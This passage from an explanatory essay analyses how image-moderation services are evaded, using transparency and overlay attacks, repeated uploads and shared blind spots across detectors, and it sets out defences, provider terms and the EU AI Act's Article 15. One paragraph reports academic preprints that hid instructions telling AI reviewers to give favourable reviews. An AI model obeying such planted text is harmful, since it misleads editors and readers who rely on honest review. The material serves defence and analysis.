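They also tested transparency themselves, on 250 unaltered pornographic pictures. They made each whole picture more transparent, with alpha at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and sent the results to Google's service and Yahoo's model. The stronger settings worked much better as attacks than the weaker ones, and Google's service resisted them better than Yahoo's model. The test did not cover guns.

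Other documented evasion also involves advertising and fraud on the web. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, includes screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Another example is the camouflaged contact details that Peng and colleagues collected from profile photos.

Authors have also hidden text in academic papers, though not in the form that Borkar and Chen imagined. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints contained instructions, hidden in white or tiny letters, for AI systems to give a favourable review. These authors wanted better reviews and did not need to reveal their names. As with the shared document that misled ChatGPT, the hidden text need not have involved image recognition, but the case shows that some authors will hide text from human readers when they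 expect a machine to read it.

The cheque, insurance and road-sign attacks have weaker support. Borkar and Chen present the cheque attack as a possibility, and Xia and Chen do the same for the insurance and road-sign attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An uploader whose picture is blocked can try another. If each altered picture has a chance p of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k pictures passes is

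1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the success rates from 2021.

| Service | One attempt | Five attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 52% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Google | 36% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Sightengine | 9% | 38% | 85% |
| PicPurify | 2% | 10% | 33% |

Even the attack's low success rate against PicPurify gives a patient attacker a fair chance. The true rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval that reaches about 10%. At that rate, an attacker who made five attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

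Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a failure with one picture does not change the odds for the next. Suppose instead that half of all gun pictures are easy to disguise, with a 62% chance of success per attempt, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is still 36%. An attacker who makes five versions of one picture then gets at least one past the service 99% of the time with an easy picture and 41% with a hard one, or 70% overall. If all versions of a picture pass or fail together, the rate stays at 36% however many the attacker tries. Attempts with photographs of five different guns are closer to independent than attempts with five versions of one photograph. The 2021 rates also depend on a search for a working setting, so attempts without that search would succeed less often.

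A website can lower these odds by closing an account the first time it blocks a picture of a weapon. The attacker then gets no second try on that account, so the chance of success returns to 36% per account on Google's figures. With five accounts, it is 89% again. The rule would also hurt honest users, because a false alarm on a toy or a kitchen knife would lock them out.

### Pictures that nobody reviews

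Many websites send flagged pictures to human reviewers, who can correct false alarms but don't see the pictures the service missed. If people upload 100 altered gun pictures and the service misses 36, the reviewers see only the other 64. Judging all 64 correctly, or hiring more reviewers for the same queue, won't find the 36 that are already public.

The queue also makes the filter look more effective than it is. The only guns in it are ones the service caught, so a manager who looks only at reviewed pictures will never see a miss. To learn the miss rate, someone has to check pictures the service passed.

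A website can look for missed images by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged uploads. If they check 1%, they have a 30% chance of seeing at least one of the 36 missed guns. Sampling is poor protection against a single upload but works much better against a campaign that repeats the same image. One advertisement in Yuan and colleagues' collection appeared 4,171 times on Tieba, in 298 posts. With a 1% sample, reviewers would expect to see it after about 100 copies and could then remove the rest.

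When violations are rare, reviewers must check many pictures to find each one. Yuan and colleagues found about one evasive advertisement per 930 pictures across both platforms, and one per 239 on Weibo, where they searched only the comments under popular accounts. A website can find more violations with the same number of reviewers by sampling more heavily from comment sections like these, but it should keep part of the sample fully random so that it can reliably estimate how common violations are on the rest of the site.

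### A second service

A second service lowers the miss rate only by catching pictures that the first one misses. If Google's service misses 36% of altered gun pictures and Sightengine misses 9%, and the two fail independently, both miss about 3%. If Google's service also misses every picture that Sightengine misses, adding it to Sightengine leaves the miss rate at 9%.

Real services tend to miss the same pictures. The four detectors in Yuan and colleagues' study each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the advertisements. If their failures had been independent, about 19% of the pictures would have passed all four, but 35.6% did. The collection included only pictures that at least one detector had missed, which makes the individual detection rates look worse than they would for all altered advertisements. That selection doesn't explain the excess, because leaving out the pictures that all four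 caught makes failures look less connected than they are. A more likely reason is that some pictures were much more distorted than others.

A second service would be nearly useless against an alpha-channel attack unless the website flattens the file first, since almost all the systems that Xia and Chen examined share the flaw. For the same reason, two products built on one underlying model are a poor pair. A general service and one that specializes in weapons are a more promising pair because their makers trained them for different purposes, but the customer should measure how often both miss the same picture.

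A website that blocks an upload when either service flags it also gets the false alarms of both. If each service wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, together they flag up to 2%, so reviewers could have twice as many false alarms to check. The website could use the second service only for categories where weapons are likely.

### Checks that don't depend on the picture

The best way to protect cheques is to decide whether to pay them without relying on image recognition. A business can send its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, with the number, payee and amount of each, and the bank then pays only if the deposited cheque matches the list. If the scanner reads a cheque for 900 as 9,000, the amount won't match, whether the cause is hidden text added by an attacker, a coffee stain or bad handwriting. Individuals who write two cheques a year are unlikely to send a list. For their cheques,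 the bank can hold large amounts until a clerk has looked at the cheque.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* recommends this general approach. It reviews published cases, mainly from ATLAS, a collection kept by the non-profit MITRE, and pairs them with measures that could have reduced the risk. It chooses these measures based on how much time and money they take, and accepts that they may be imperfect. For an insurer, phoning a hospital is cheaper than making a model resistant to every altered X-ray.

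Website moderation has no equivalent of the payer's list, because there is no record of what an uploaded photograph should show. The seller's description and past listings help a little. For example, a listing titled "camera" is worth checking more closely if the account usually sells ammunition.

### Limits on near-identical uploads

An attacker who searches for a working overlay sends many versions of the same photograph, and software can detect this. A perceptual hash reduces a picture to a short string of bits, so that similar pictures get similar strings. Yuan and colleagues used 128-bit strings to compare the frames of animated pictures. The strings of two identical frames match exactly, while those of two unrelated frames differ in about 64 bits, or half.

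A website can use the same hashing method to compare each upload with those it recently blocked. If the hashes of a new picture and a blocked one differ in only a few bits, for example 6 of 128, the new picture is probably another version, and the website can hold it for a reviewer even if the service now finds nothing wrong. The software should compute the hash from the flattened picture, because otherwise an attacker could change what people see without changing the stored colours. Rotating, cropping or heavily covering a picture can change the hash a lot, so the method is less effective against careful attackers than lazy ones.

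The website should compare uploads across accounts. The 4,171 copies of the Tieba advertisement came from 251 accounts, or about 17 copies each, so only a strict limit per account would have made a difference. Of the 3,552 accounts that posted such pictures on the two platforms, 1,676 were legitimate accounts that criminals had taken over, which would not look new or suspicious.

The cloud provider is less able to impose such limits. Li and colleagues' longest search took fewer than 3,000 queries, and they point out that many websites legitimately send large numbers of pictures in a short time. A limit low enough to stop that search would also block ordinary customers. Providers could also withhold confidence scores, but Li and colleagues note that customers would then find the results harder to interpret.

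### What providers accept responsibility for

Providers' terms put much of this risk on the customer. Google Cloud's standard terms have long barred "High Risk Activities", uses in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage to property or the environment. That wording very likely rules out using the Cloud Vision API to steer a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a website that uses the API to filter pictures of guns.

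AWS's advice for public-safety uses of Rekognition concerns face matching. It recommends a confidence threshold of at least 99% and human review before anyone acts on a match. The high threshold protects people from false matches, but using it for weapon detection would make guns easier to miss, because an overlay could hide one by lowering its score from 99.5 to 98. Customers who copy a recommended threshold should check whether it was meant to prevent false matches or missed detections.

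Providers have been willing to listen to reports of attacks. Li and colleagues told all the companies they tested and received "very active and positive acknowledgements", and Microsoft considered AlphaDog for a bounty award, though neither response commits a company to a fix. The reward criteria that Google published for AI products in October 2023 covered altered inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something to an attacker's advantage, and excluded wrong answers without a convincing route to harm. A missed gun in an online demo might therefore be excluded, while a repeatable way to get past a filter in use would be more likely to qualify. Google has since reorganised its programme, so a researcher should read the current rules before testing or reporting.

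### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should guard against with technical solutions suited to the system's risks and context. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so a company can't tell from the text alone whether missing 2% of altered pictures would be acceptable.

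These duties don't apply yet because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

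Most of the uses in this debate seem to fall outside both lists. Annex III covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A marketplace's weapon filter, a cheque scanner and a journal's review software don't obviously belong to any of them. Software that reads X-rays is more likely to count, because Annex I includes medical devices. Annex I also includes cars, but in Section B, for which the Act leaves most technical requirements to vehicle law. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) adds an Article 60a that lets member states allow real-world tests of Section B products against requirements that include Article 15.

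*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes adversarial changes to a model's input from non-adversarial ones, such as pictures unlike those it was trained on. A pale reflection on a shop window is non-adversarial, while a white patch that someone adds to beat a filter is adversarial, even if the pixels are much the same. The amendments to the Act make this distinction more important. Under a new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This doesn't cover the accuracy or robustness requirements, so the company would still have to show that its system can handle the reflection.

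Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and they intend their analysis to help develop the technical standards and measurement methods meant to make Article 15 usable. The company that markets the high-risk system is mainly responsible for complying. If it rents image recognition from a cloud provider, it has to answer for a model that it can't inspect and that the provider may replace.
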